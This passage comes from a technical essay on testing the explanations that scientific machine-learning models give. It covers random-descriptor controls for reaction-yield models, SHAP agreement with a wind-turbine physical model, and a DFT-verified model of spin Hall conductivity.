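That argument does not carry over directly to regression. All 24 datasets involve two-way classification, where two models can both predict "yes" even if one gives it a probability of 55% and the other 95%. A regression model that misses an interaction will predict different numbers from one that captures it, and the error would be detectable with enough data. Some of the measured gap may also come from using different SHAP algorithms for the tree ensembles and the linear model.

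The experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central is also weak. It is meant to rule out random variation in training by comparing XGBoost models trained with different seeds. Their SHAP rankings had a correlation of exactly 1.000, but the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model again.

*Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences* (Li, Wang and Barnard, 2024) compares models that predict the fractal dimension, a measure of surface complexity, of simulated metal nanoparticles. A random forest, XGBoost and a neural network had $R^2$ values of 0.74, 0.74 and 0.75. The two tree ensembles ranked the features similarly, but the network's ranking was clearly different. The network's ranking was based on its connection weights, which trees do not have, so the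 use of a different measure may explain part of the difference. Integrated gradients, SHAP and permutation importance also gave different results for some features when applied to the same network.

They think that scientists should use this diversity and stay in control of the interpretation. They propose collecting a set of accurate models, then searching it for the ones that best match scientists' expectations and domain knowledge. This is reasonable if the knowledge is well established and the team wants a model that is consistent with it. But if a team selects a model because it agrees with their expectations, that agreement is not evidence for either the model or the expectations.

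### When all good models agree

A natural response is to trust only the features that matter in every good model. Mahdian and colleagues draw this lesson from their electrospinning study, in which all 21 models ranked solution concentration first. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes a strict version that keeps a statement about importance only if every sufficiently accurate model agrees on it. Much of a typical averaged ranking fails this test. Averaging can hide disagreement between models, since a feature that ranks first in half of them and last in the others ends up in the middle.

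Agreement among accurate models is evidence of association, because if every accurate model in a broad class relies on a feature, no model in that class can predict the measurements as well without it. The electrospinning result is stronger evidence than most because it comes from a designed experiment. The experimenters set each of the four features to planned levels and kept the surrounding conditions constant, so concentration was unlikely to be a proxy for some hidden difference between runs.

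Datasets compiled from the literature lack this protection. *Clever Materials* (2026) tests whether information such as author identity or publication date could account for the success of materials models. Proxy models based on such information were competitive at classifying the efficiency of perovskites, a family of solar-cell materials, and at predicting the thermal stability of porous crystals called metal–organic frameworks. They were almost useless for predicting battery capacity. Where such a shortcut works, every accurate model trained on the data may use it, and all of them may then give high importance to the descriptors that reveal who made a material or when.

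The models can also agree because they all lack the same variable. In loan data that Donnelly and colleagues analysed, one feature was clearly important across all good models when it was the only input, but its range of importance included zero after the team added other features. To account for unrecorded variables, they raise the loss limit $\epsilon$, which admits more models and usually widens the range of importance. The limit must be high enough to include the model that would be correct at each possible value of the missing variables. The data cannot show how much those variables matter, so choosing the limit requires judgement. The steel study's 21 inputs omit carbon content, the main determinant of a steel's hardness, so no ranking of them could show that carbon makes one steel harder than another.

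Both $H/E_r$ and $P_{\max}/S^2$ were among the leading inputs of the random forest, XGBoost and the plain network, so both would pass a test of agreement among them. But all three models learned from the same steels, with inputs calculated from the same area function, and two of them performed worst on the fourth steel. $P_{\max}/S^2$ is the safer choice because the equations show that the area cancels out of it, whether or not the models agree. Testing $H/E_r$ would require changing what the models share, for example by repeating the indents with another tip and recalibrating. Two models of spin Hall conductivity, discussed below, also agree on a feature, but researchers could check that feature with first-principles calculations.

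## Chemical reaction yields: the test with random descriptors

The tree ensembles in the steel study may have learned mostly to recognise the three training steels. A simple test for this problem is to replace the descriptors with random numbers and see whether the model gets worse. The test came out of a 2018 dispute among chemists over a model that predicted reaction yields. A yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the most that the starting materials could form.

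### A model of a palladium reaction

The Buchwald–Hartwig reaction uses a palladium catalyst to join an amine to an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying a halogen such as chlorine or bromine. Drug chemists rely on the reaction, but it often works poorly when a molecule contains an isoxazole, a five-membered ring with adjacent oxygen and nitrogen atoms. Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, in *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (2018), measured how well the reaction works with various isoxazoles added.

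A robot at the drug company Merck tested every combination of 15 halides, 4 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and adjust its reactivity), 3 bases and 23 additives, always with the same amine. It ran 4,608 reactions, including controls. After the team removed the controls and one additive, 3,955 reactions remained for modelling.

The team described each reaction with 120 numbers, or descriptors, calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of molecules. The descriptors included charges on atoms, orbital energies and NMR shifts, which reflect the electronic surroundings of an atom. A random forest trained on a random 70% of the reactions predicted the yields of the rest with a typical error of 7.8 percentage points and an $R^2$ of 0.92. A small neural network did slightly worse, and linear models did much worse. When the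 team left eight additives out of training, the forest's error on them was 11.3 points, with an $R^2$ of 0.83.

The team ranked the descriptors by permutation importance, retraining the forest after each shuffle. Four of the top five described the additive, including the energy of its lowest empty orbital and the NMR shift of C3, the ring carbon next to the nitrogen. The team took this to suggest that additives that readily accept electrons harm the reaction. They proposed that palladium inserts into the additive's nitrogen–oxygen bond instead of reacting with the halide.

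They tested this by mixing two isoxazoles with a palladium complex. The one with the smallest C3 shift among the eight left-out additives did not react. The one with the largest shift formed a new compound within an hour, and its spectra indicated that palladium had inserted into the nitrogen–oxygen bond. In competition with an aryl bromide, this isoxazole reacted with roughly half of the palladium.

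This is good evidence that palladium can react with some isoxazoles, regardless of what the model had learned. It doesn't show how much of the lost yield this reaction explains, because the test used only two isoxazoles and a different palladium complex. The team wrote that "one should be hesitant to perform direct causal inference" from such a ranking, and that chemists could have reached the hypothesis in other ways.

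### The control

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) read the paper when it first appeared online. According to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), they found flaws in its graphs and tables and helped the authors fix bugs in the code. They then adapted the laboratory control experiment, which leaves out the ingredient that supposedly makes an experiment work. They replaced each reagent's chemical descriptors with random numbers, using the same numbers every time that reagent appeared, and retrained the model.

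The model predicted yields almost as well with random descriptors as with chemical ones. For the random split of the data, Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues (2023) report an error of 7.9 points and an $R^2$ of 0.91 with random descriptors, against 7.8 and 0.92 with chemical descriptors, in their review of the field, *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction*. Chuang and Keiser concluded in their *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* that the original study's design could not distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained on random values. Keiser did not think this made the chemistry irrelevant. "It just means that this machine learning study has failed to prove it," he told UCSF.

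### Why random numbers are enough

Suppose a training set contains three additives, P, Q and R, and a fourth, S, turns up later:

| Additive | C3 shift (ppm) | Random number | Average yield in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 147 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Q | 155 | 0.13 | 50% |
| R | 160 | 0.46 | 45% |
| S (new) | 148 | 0.20 | none |

A decision tree with the C3 shift as its input can separate P from the others at 151 and then Q from R at 157. A tree with the random number as its input can separate Q from the others at 0.3 and then R from P at 0.6. Both trees put each additive in its own group and predict yields of 20%, 50% and 45%. The random numbers have no chemical meaning, but the tree can use them to tell the additives apart.

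The same holds for the full model. Write the prediction as $f(d_a, d_h, d_l, d_b)$, where the four inputs are the descriptors of the additive, halide, ligand and base. If the random numbers $r$ differ from reagent to reagent, we can define a second function by

$$\tilde f(r_a, r_h, r_l, r_b) = f(d_a, d_h, d_l, d_b)$$

for every combination of known reagents. The two functions make identical predictions for all these reactions, so accuracy on them cannot show that a model uses the chemical content of its descriptors. In principle, training might find $\tilde f$ harder to learn than $f$. The errors of 7.9 and 7.8 points show that here it was almost as easy.

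A random split practically guarantees that every reagent in the test set also appears in the training set, so the model is predicting new combinations of reagents it has already seen. Each additive takes part in about 180 reactions, about 126 of them in the training set. The chance that all 180 land in the test set is around $10^{-94}$. For a typical test reaction, the training set contains about ten reactions that differ from it only in the halide and about 15 that differ only in the additive.

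The trees' predictions differ only for S. The first tree groups S with P, which has a similar C3 shift, and predicts 20%. The second groups S with Q, because S and Q happen to have similar random numbers, and predicts 50%. If the C3 shift affects the yield, the first prediction will tend to be more accurate.

Descriptors can also rank as important merely because they identify the additive. A forest trained on random numbers would still rely heavily on the additive's columns if additives strongly affect the yield. High scores for additive descriptors are therefore evidence that the choice of additive matters, but not that any particular property of it does. The dataset has 3,955 rows but only 22 additives, so at most 22 distinct values of the C3 shift can be compared with the yields.

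### Testing on new reagents

*Response to Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling"* (Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chemical descriptors do significantly better than random ones on reagents left out of training. Chuang and Keiser had found that their random-descriptor control also performed well in tests of this kind. Both results are possible because, when an additive is left out, the random descriptors still identify the halide, ligand and base. A model can then predict roughly the average yield for that combination, which works well if the additive has an average effect. Estrada told Chemistry World that a fair test needs additives with more extreme effects, because the random models cannot predict those.

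Zahrt, Henle and Denmark (2020), in *Cautionary Guidelines for Machine Learning Studies with Combinatorial Datasets*, show how much the results depend on the way data are split into training and test sets. They used 1,075 reactions from their own laboratory, combining 43 catalysts with five imines and five thiols. The models predicted how strongly a catalyst favours one mirror-image form of the product. For each type of split, they were trained on 384 reactions and tested on the other 691. With a random split, none of three sets of chemical descriptors did significantly better than random numbers. When certain catalysts and starting materials were reserved for testing, all three sets beat both random numbers and plain labels, and one set was clearly the best. For reactions in which the catalyst and both starting materials were new, the random-number model's predictions were useless, as expected.

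Zahrt and colleagues regard such tests as a minimum requirement for interpreting a model. The same idea applies to materials, where what to leave out of training depends on what the model is for. A random split of Yeh's concrete dataset can put a mix at 28 days in the training set and the same mix at 90 days in the test set. A model meant for new recipes should be tested on recipes that are absent from the training data at every age. For a model meant for new families of alloys or crystals, whole families should be left out of training.

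### What the reply restored

Abigail Doyle, who led the Princeton side of the original study, returned to the question with a new team in *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021). They credit the exchange with Chuang and Keiser for changing how the group tests its models. They left out one additive at a time, trained on the other 21 and predicted the yields of all reactions with the missing additive. They compared seven algorithms with two baselines: a random forest with random descriptors, and the average training yield for the same halide, ligand and base.

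Only the random forest with chemical descriptors significantly beat both baselines. Its advantage over random descriptors was between 2% and 6%, which the team considers too small to make the model more useful for prediction. Its typical error ranged from 5 points for some additives to 25 for others. On a second dataset, of 740 reactions that replace an alcohol's hydroxyl group with fluorine, neither the chemical models nor the baselines performed clearly better.

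So the reply was right that the descriptors carry some information that applies to new isoxazoles, but this does not validate the 2018 ranking. When Żurański and colleagues replaced individual additive descriptors with noise, most of the effects were small and statistically insignificant, because related descriptors could substitute for the one replaced. The forest also fitted its training reactions much better than new ones, which the team says hinders mechanistic interpretation.

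Replacing all the descriptors of the halides, ligands or bases with noise made no significant difference. But the test left out only additives, so the other reagents were always in the training set, and their descriptors only had to identify them. Testing whether the halide descriptors contain useful chemistry would require leaving out halides. Voinarovska and colleagues did this with a different model that used structural fingerprints, which record the fragments a molecule contains. Its predictions were moderately good for reactive halides but worse for less reactive ones, such as chlorides.

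Even the advantage on new additives may not come specifically from the quantum-mechanical descriptors. Voinarovska and colleagues cite a comparison by Haywood and colleagues, who used another kind of model, support vector regression. Its typical error on left-out additives was 17.4 points with structural fingerprints and 23.1 with DFT descriptors.

### The C3 shift, read again

The C3 shift remained the most important descriptor in the 2021 analysis. This time the team plotted the average predicted yield against the shift and found a step at about 150 ppm, with higher predicted yields above it. Additives below the step mostly have a hydrogen atom on C3, while those above it have some other group there. The model had apparently used the shift, a continuous quantity, as a marker for whether C3 carries a hydrogen atom.

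That observation led to a revised mechanism, in which palladium first inserts into the nitrogen–oxygen bond and the isoxazole then loses the hydrogen on C3 and rearranges. The team added the compound that one additive would form in this way to the coupling reaction, and it severely inhibited the reaction. This supports a causal claim because the chemists changed what was in the flask. They point out that the plot had not suggested that the rearranged product was the poison; that idea came from their knowledge of isoxazole chemistry.

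Benzo[d]isoxazole, the isoxazole that reacted with palladium in the original experiment, has a hydrogen on C3 and so fits the revised mechanism. But the 2018 paper describes it as the left-out additive with the largest C3 shift, and on the 2021 curve larger shifts go with higher yields. The original ranking could not have shown this conflict, because permutation importance does not indicate whether a larger shift raises or lowers the predicted yield.

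### Designing the data for the test

In a 2025 study that Doyle also co-authored, Souza, Ricke and colleagues included held-out molecules in the experimental design from the start. They wanted to predict which aryl and alkyl bromides a nickel catalyst can join under one set of conditions. They grouped 2,776 commercially available alkyl bromides by their DFT descriptors and began with the molecule nearest the centre of each group. They then added the alkyl bromides with the most uncertain model predictions, in batches of 12, and combined each batch with eight aryl bromides.

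One test set contained 26 alkyl bromides that the model never trained on. A second contained four aryl bromides that were absent from the first four rounds of training. After the fourth round, the model's $R^2$ on these four was nearly as high as on the original eight aryl bromides. Training on some of their reactions still improved its predictions for them considerably.

The team also found that models with only DFT descriptors did about as well as models that also had fingerprints, and better than models with fingerprints alone. Since fingerprints identify molecules too, labelling alone is unlikely to explain the advantage of the DFT descriptors. The fingerprints were at a disadvantage, though, because they had 2,048 entries and there were only 892 training reactions. Compressing them to 15 numbers helped only a little. Dombrowski, Pandey and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison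 with labels, using reactions from the drug company AbbVie. DFT descriptors combined with fingerprints predicted yields better than labels did, but the models generalised only modestly to new starting materials.

The nickel model's importance ranking still needs careful interpretation. Its top three descriptors all describe the alkyl bromides, which Souza and colleagues note is consistent with a dataset of about 60 alkyl bromides and only 12 aryl bromides. The ranking might have been different for the same chemistry if the dataset had the opposite balance. The top two descriptors also sort the alkyl bromides into familiar structural classes, much as the C3 shift sorted the isoxazoles.

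### Neural networks can read labels too

Nothing in the argument about labels depends on decision trees. Suppose each of the 22 additives has at least 22 random descriptors, arranged as the rows of a matrix $R$. The rows are then almost certainly linearly independent, so there is a weight matrix $W$ with

$$RW = I.$$

A network's first layer could use these weights to turn the random numbers into 22 outputs, one per additive, with the output for the additive present equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. Later layers could then learn a separate effect for each additive. With fewer descriptors, the numbers still identify the additives, but a network needs its nonlinear layers to tell them apart.

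Networks that take molecular structures as input instead of descriptor tables can also use that input just to identify each molecule, because a structure does this as well as a random number. High scores on random splits of the palladium data are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned transferable chemistry. Voinarovska and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.957 for one graph network on these data but only 0.049 on varied reactions from AstraZeneca's laboratory notebooks. *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* reports 0.934 on the palladium data for Yield-BERT, a network based on a language model, while no model reached 0.474 on a diverse set of amide-forming reactions. Noise explains part of these drops, since published yields for the same reaction often differ by many points.

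When the 2021 analysis left out one additive at a time, the neural network with chemical descriptors did not significantly outperform the random forest with random descriptors. An attribution method could still rank that network's 120 inputs, and the ranking might be faithful to the network, but the network's accuracy gives no reason to think the ranking reflects chemistry.

Networks in biology can also fail to use the information in their inputs. Bessant (2025) examined several published deep-learning models that predict how strongly a cancer drug affects a cell line from the drug's chemical structure and molecular measurements of the cells. By experimenting with the models and comparing them with simple benchmarks, Bessant found that the drug features contributed nothing to the models' performance.

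Anyone who can retrain a model can run the random-descriptor control, without access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Controls for Scientific Machine Learning*, also by Chuang and Keiser, argues for making such controls routine. Related tests randomise a model's weights or its training labels instead. For a table of materials data, a team would give each alloy or recipe its own fixed random numbers, keep the real values of conditions that vary, such as age or temperature, and run the comparison on both a random split and one that leaves out whole groups.

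## Wind turbines: comparing explanations with a simple physical model

A simple physical model predicts a wind turbine's output fairly well from the weather, whereas chemists have no formula that gives a reaction's yield from the charges on its atoms. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) use such a physical model to check explanations of a trained model. They compute attribution scores for both models and measure how closely the scores agree.

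### From wind to power

Air of density $\rho$ that passes through a rotor of area $A$ at speed $v$ carries kinetic energy, and the turbine turns part of it into power:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_p\,\rho A v^3.$$

The power coefficient $c_p$ is the fraction of the wind's power that the turbine captures. It can't exceed 59.3%, the Betz limit, because air that lost all its energy would stop behind the rotor and block the flow.

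A power curve shows a turbine's output at each wind speed. The turbines in this study produce nothing below about 4 m/s. Above that, output rises steeply, roughly with the cube of wind speed, until the generator reaches its maximum at the rated speed, around 12 m/s. In stronger wind the blades change angle to let some of the power past, so the output stays level, and above about 25 m/s the turbine shuts down for safety. *UniWind* (2026), a forecasting model with a power curve built in, learns the exponent from data instead of fixing it at three, because turbine efficiency can make a real farm's output depart from the cubic law.

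Below the rated speed, air that is 5% denser gives 5% more power, the same gain as from a 1.6% increase in wind speed. The international standard IEC 61400-12-1 corrects for density by multiplying the measured wind speed by the cube root of the relative density. At full output, density does not affect power.

Turbulence matters partly because turbines record ten-minute averages. Turbulence intensity is the standard deviation of the wind speed in that interval divided by its mean. Suppose the wind blows at 6 m/s for five minutes and at 10 m/s for the other five. The mean speed is 8 m/s, but the average of the cubed speeds is 608, compared with 512 for a steady 8 m/s wind, so a turbine that follows the cubic law produces 19% more power. Near the rated speed, the effect reverses. If the wind alternates between 10 and 14 m/s, the turbine loses power in the lulls and gains none in the gusts. If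 a model has learned this, turbulence should receive positive scores at low wind speeds and negative scores near 12 m/s.

### Scoring the agreement

Letzgus and Müller's physical model applies the standard's corrections for density and turbulence to the manufacturer's power curve. It is not fitted to the turbine's own records. The trained models use the same three inputs: wind speed, air density and turbulence intensity. With so few inputs, exact Shapley values take little computation.

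The reference input combines the lowest value of each input in the training data, where the turbine produces almost nothing. The scores therefore add up to nearly the whole output, and engineers can plot them against wind speed much as they would plot a power curve. For each input, Letzgus and Müller then correlate the trained model's scores with the physical model's scores over a representative set of data points. The overall agreement is a weighted sum of these correlations:

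$$R^2_{\text{phys}} = 0.8\,R^2_{v} + 0.15\,R^2_{\rho} + 0.05\,R^2_{\text{TI}}.$$

A correlation compares the pattern of the scores and ignores their size, so a network that gives density exactly twice the effect it has in the physical model still gets a perfect correlation for density. This is useful because the simple model may understate the effects of density and turbulence. The trained models that agreed with its pattern still gave both variables larger effects than the simple model did, and more advanced simulations also suggest larger effects.

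Comparing scores over a whole dataset also avoids some of the problems of comparing single scores. In models A and B of concrete strength, superplasticiser had the same score at 6 kg, although the models' predictions moved in opposite directions there. Its scores differ between the models at 5 kg and 7 kg, so a correlation over many dosages would distinguish the two models.

### Accuracy and agreement over a full year

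The data come from four 2 MW turbines at one site, with a weather mast nearby, and cover two years. After removing stoppages and periods when the operator had throttled the turbines, the team had about 50,000 ten-minute records per turbine. They used one year for training, with a random fifth of it set aside for validation, and the other year for testing.

They compared a random forest, two models that fit a separate linear or polynomial function to each of six ranges of wind speed, and two neural networks. The small network has two layers of three neurons each, and the large one has layers of 100, 100 and 50 neurons. The table gives the typical test error averaged over the four turbines. It also gives the agreement on density and turbulence for the turbines with the lowest and highest average agreement.

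| Model | Mean test error (kW) | Density, turbine A | Turbulence, turbine A | Density, turbine B | Turbulence, turbine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 43.77 | – | – | – | – |
| Piecewise linear | 36.63 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 35.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Piecewise polynomial | 35.33 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Small network | 34.45 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
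| Large network | 33.64 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The large network was the most accurate, with an error of 1.7% of a turbine's maximum output. Its agreement with the physical model was among the best on turbine B and among the worst on turbine A. The table omits wind speed because agreement on it was 1.00 for every model on every turbine. Any model whose output rises steeply with wind speed and then levels off at 2 MW will score close to 1.00.

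Networks with the same design and data also learned different things depending on their random starting weights. With the three inputs weighted equally, the agreement of ten large networks with the physical model ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 on turbine D, although their test errors typically differed by only about 0.2 kW. The small networks varied even more on turbine A, from 0.49 to 0.87. Steel hardness models also gave different rankings when retrained with another seed, but the researchers had no physical model of hardness for judging which version was more plausible.

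Low agreement on turbine A could be due to inaccuracy in the physical model used as the reference. Its error there was 53.5 kW, compared with 37 to 42 kW on the other three turbines, so the trained models had more to correct. If the turbine's wind sensor reads slightly low, for example, a good model should depart from the manufacturer's curve. But the ten small networks can't all have learned the right correction, since they differ from one another.

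Researchers have some choice in which physical model to use as the reference. In an earlier paper, *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models*, Letzgus (2022) built the physical model for two turbines from power curves averaged over each turbine's own training data, with errors of 43.6 and 35.4 kW. Such a curve fits the turbine better than the manufacturer's curve, but it is less independent of the data the networks learn from.

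### Predicting a year from a few weeks

The strongest argument for the method comes from models trained on little data. Letzgus and Müller trained models on periods of two weeks to a year, spread over the training year, and tested each on the full test year. Many models trained on less than six months of data did badly on the test year despite promising validation errors. A few trained on only two weeks still beat the physical model over that year.

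An engineer with only a few weeks of data would like to know in advance which models will have small test errors. For training periods of up to three months, the correlation between validation error and test error was only 0.26. The correlation between agreement with the physical model and test error was −0.63, so models closer to the physical one tended to have smaller errors. Squaring the correlations, agreement accounts for about 40% of the variation in test error and validation error for about 7%.

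For example, suppose a random forest is trained on data from a calm fortnight in which the wind never exceeds 10 m/s. It can't predict more power than the maximum in its training data, so at 13 m/s it may predict 1,200 kW when the turbine produces 2,000 kW. The validation rows come from the same fortnight, so they don't reveal the problem. The physical model can reveal it because it needs no power measurements and can therefore provide scores for any weather.

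The comparison is somewhat biased against validation error, though. The team drew the validation rows at random from the training period, so many are only ten minutes away from a training row. Holding out a continuous stretch of time would be a harder test, although it still could not cover a season missing from the training period. The team also excluded the models that failed to beat the physical model on the validation rows, about 9% of the total. This narrows the range of validation errors, which tends to lower their correlation with anything else.

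Agreement on wind speed alone correlated with test error at −0.84, more strongly than the combined score did. The correlation was −0.61 for density and −0.26 for turbulence. (The paper misprints the labels, but it lists the inputs in this order throughout.) Much of the finding may therefore be that a model with the wrong basic power curve makes large errors over a year. An engineer could spot such a model without Shapley values by plotting its predictions against wind speed next to the manufacturer's curve. Letzgus and Müller do not compare their criterion with this simpler check.

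After a full year of training, the opposite problem appears. Wind speed has 80% of the weight in the agreement score, but every model agrees with the physical one on wind speed, so all the differences come from the other 20%. The choice of weights therefore affects how large the differences look, although the team argues that it doesn't affect the findings because the scores for the three inputs must add up to the output. The full-year models scored within a seemingly narrow range, from 0.87 to 0.98, yet the lowest-scoring model failed to capture most of the physical relationships. Reporting the three correlations separately would be clearer.

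### Pushing a network towards the physics

On turbine A, the large network with the lowest test error (34.36 kW) had an agreement of 0.898. Letzgus and Müller tried three ways to raise the agreement: increasing the penalty on large weights, removing training rows where the physical model was off by more than a set amount, and training the network only on the physical model's errors, then adding its output to the physical model's. All three raised it, to as much as 0.965. Some of the resulting models had a test error of only about 35 kW, less than 2% higher.

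These results don't show that the adjusted models are more robust. The models had a full year of training data, and the team doesn't report testing them in unfamiliar conditions. The earlier correlation came from models that had not been steered towards agreement, so it may not hold for the adjusted ones.

Two of the methods raise agreement almost by construction. Filtering removes the rows that contradict the physical model. In the third method, the combined model's Shapley values are the sum of those for the physical model and the network's correction, so they will resemble the physical model's unless the correction is large. The same issue arose with the steel network that had a built-in hardness formula. The heavier weight penalty is more informative because it contains no physics. It improved agreement on density but worsened it on turbulence, and the overall score rose partly because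 density counts three times as much.

Letzgus and Müller acknowledge that their measure penalises any departure from the physical model, even one that corrects a known weakness. They therefore use it to reject models with poor agreement, not to select the model with the highest agreement. This is sensible, because the piecewise linear model had the highest average agreement on three of the four turbines but was the least accurate of the trained models. The physical model also has visible faults, such as abrupt jumps in the density and turbulence scores around the wind speed at which the turbine starts.

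The turbulence correction is the least reliable part of the physical model. After publication, the team found a small mistake in it, which they report in *XAI4WindPowerCurves*, the study's code repository. They say that the findings stand but the numbers change slightly. In *Impact of inflow conditions and turbine placement*, Vratsinis, Marini and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the standard's own correction can correct too much or too little. They studied more than 40 turbines in the North Sea and found that turbulence affected turbines in the wake of others differently, especially in light winds. The standard was written for single, isolated turbines, so if a network's turbulence effect differs from the standard's for a turbine deep inside a large wind farm, the network may be right.

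### A loss of known size

Letzgus and Müller also tested whether attribution can recover the size of an effect, using yaw misalignment, the angle between the direction a turbine faces and the wind direction. They added random misalignments of up to 15° to the data and, below the rated speed, multiplied the recorded power by the cube of the angle's cosine, which removes about 10% of the power at 15°. They then trained a small network on the altered data, with misalignment as a fourth input, and compared the attribution score for misalignment with the power loss they had imposed.

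A simplified example with only wind speed and misalignment as inputs shows why the reference input matters. A turbine that would produce 1,000 kW facing directly into a 10 m/s wind produces 901 kW when it is misaligned by 15°, so the true loss from misalignment is 99 kW.

When the reference is calm air with no misalignment, adding the misalignment before the wind has no effect, because there is no power to lose, while adding it after the wind reduces power by 99 kW. The Shapley value of misalignment is the average of these two effects, about −49 kW, or half the true loss. If average conditions are 7 m/s and 7.5° of misalignment, using them as the reference also gives about −49 kW, this time because the comparison is with a turbine that is already misaligned and in a weaker wind. The score is −99 kW only if the reference is the same turbine in the same wind with no misalignment.

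For the third kind of reference, the team set the misalignment to zero and gave density and turbulence their expected values at the measured wind speed. This reference produced scores close to the true losses, but the all-minimum reference and the training average did not. The average is the usual choice in wind energy, so published scores for faults of this kind may be far from the true losses even when the model is accurate.

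In one September record, the turbine produced roughly 100 kW less than the network's power curve for average conditions, and in a February record it produced about 40 kW more. The scores attributed the September shortfall to unfavourable air. In February, they showed a considerable loss from misalignment, which favourable conditions had hidden. Comparing output with the power curve alone would suggest that the fault was in September.

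This test is stronger than agreement with a physical model because the team knew the true effect. It is also easier than finding real faults, because the misalignment was random, and so unrelated to the weather, and the loss followed a smooth formula. On a real turbine, misalignment may be more common in gusty or shifting winds, and a network could then confuse its effect with that of turbulence. The team points out that an engineer who measures misalignment can monitor it directly. They think the method is more useful for influences that are harder to monitor, such as blade angles or neighbouring turbines, provided that the model captures those effects.

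### Other wind farms and other checks

Results from four turbines at one site are limited evidence for a general rule. The turbines experience nearly the same weather, so the models trained on them aren't four independent tests. Letzgus had earlier found a similar pattern by training networks only on records close to the manufacturer's curve and testing them on the rest, but only on one turbine at the same site. No replication at another site appears to have been published by December 2026, though the turbine data are open and the trained models are available in Technische Universität Berlin's *models_XAI4WindPowerCurves* (2025).

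*Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process for Building Terrain-Incorporating Wind Power Curves* (2026) uses a larger dataset, with two years of data from 66 turbines, and tests its models on each turbine in turn after training on the others. Researchers could use a similar design to test whether a trained model's agreement with a physical model predicts its error on a turbine it has never seen. This matters in practice because planners sometimes apply a power curve from an old wind farm to a new one that has no output data yet (*Domain-Adapted Power Curve for Cross-Farm Applications*, 2026).

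The closest extension is *Integrating Physics and Data-Driven Approaches* (Gijón, Eiraudo and colleagues, 2025), which studies four turbines at La Haute Borne in France. It subtracts a physical model's prediction from the measured power and explains the remainder, rather than comparing a network's explanation with physics. One network estimates the power coefficient within the Betz limit, and the power equation turns this into a prediction. A second network, with eight inputs, predicts the remaining error. The average absolute error was 16.3 kW for the physical part alone and 11.7 kW for the two together, about the same as for an ordinary network (12.0 kW). Because SHAP explains the correction to the physics, this design does not penalise a model for improving on it.

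In the second network, higher outdoor temperatures had more negative scores, which Gijón and colleagues attribute to less efficient conversion to electricity in warm conditions. Lower air density seems at least as likely an explanation. Air at 30 °C is about 10% less dense than air at 0 °C, and the physical part cannot account for this because its only inputs are wind speed, blade angle and rotor speed. Both explanations fit the scores, but a team could distinguish them by adding measured density to the physical part and checking whether the temperature effect disappears. Gijón and colleagues warn that the patterns need not be causal. When they tried to rebuild the correction from simple curves fitted to the SHAP plots, the result predicted poorly, mainly because the inputs are interdependent.

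Other wind-power studies check explanations against weaker evidence than a physical model. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Can we trust explainable artificial intelligence in wind power forecasting?*, retrain a model without each feature and treat the increase in error as the feature's real importance. This increase is measurable, but a feature can appear unimportant because another one replaces it, as happened with the loading exponent in the steel study. Southam, Fan and Li (2026), in *Multistep and Multivariate Time Series Explainability with GradientSHAP*, explain day-ahead forecasts with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs. They judge the results by domain knowledge and report "significant alignment with real-world dynamics", but have no physical model to measure that alignment.

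## Spin Hall conductivity: testing an explanation with first-principles calculations

In some metals, an electric current pushes electrons with opposite spins towards opposite sides, which creates a flow of spin at right angles to the current. The spin Hall conductivity (SHC) measures how much spin flow a given electric field produces. Engineers look for high values for spintronic devices, which use spin as well as charge. All values here are in the usual unit, (ħ/e)(S/cm). Platinum, the standard material, has an SHC above 1,600.

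The turbine study could only compare its networks with a simplified power curve. For SHC, physicists can use DFT to calculate a crystal's electron states and then its SHC. This requires no fitting to a dataset and works even for compounds that nobody has made. The calculation covers only the intrinsic SHC, which comes from the electron states and not from electrons scattering off defects. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) calculated it for over 20,000 crystals in *Spin-orbitronic materials with record spin-charge conversion from high-throughput ab initio calculations*. They note that experiments on the same material often give very different values, partly because nobody can measure a spin current directly. A new DFT calculation is therefore a good check on a model trained on DFT values, but a weaker check on whether the model predicts what a laboratory would measure.

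*Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification* (Mahshook and Banerjee, July 2026) uses DFT to test its own inferences from SHAP scores. It treats the explanation as a hypothesis that a new calculation could contradict.

### A model based on chemical formulas

The data came from *Accelerating spin Hall conductivity predictions via machine learning* (2024), in which Zhao, Lai and colleagues trained graph networks on 9,249 DFT values. Those networks take the crystal structure as input, whereas Mahshook and Banerjee's random forest uses 211 descriptors that they computed from the chemical formula alone. Of these, 118 give the fraction of each element, and the rest describe properties such as the share of valence electrons in s, p, d and f orbitals.

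Different crystals with the same formula have identical descriptors, so the team kept only the most stable crystal for each formula, which left 7,513 compositions. This step matters because SHC also depends on structure. Its standard deviation among crystals with the same formula averaged 259, more than twice the forest's mean error.

That error was 114.5 on 1,503 held-out compositions. Mahshook and Banerjee quote 118.7 and 126.7 for the two graph networks, although Zhao and colleagues give 115.4 for the better one. Since the forest's error varied by about 3.6 between random splits, the forest and the better network are roughly equally accurate. The team claims only that the forest is accurate enough to be worth examining. They also trained a Gaussian process, which makes smooth predictions and estimates their uncertainty, on the same data and descriptors. Its mean error was 127.

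### From SHAP scores to a hypothesis

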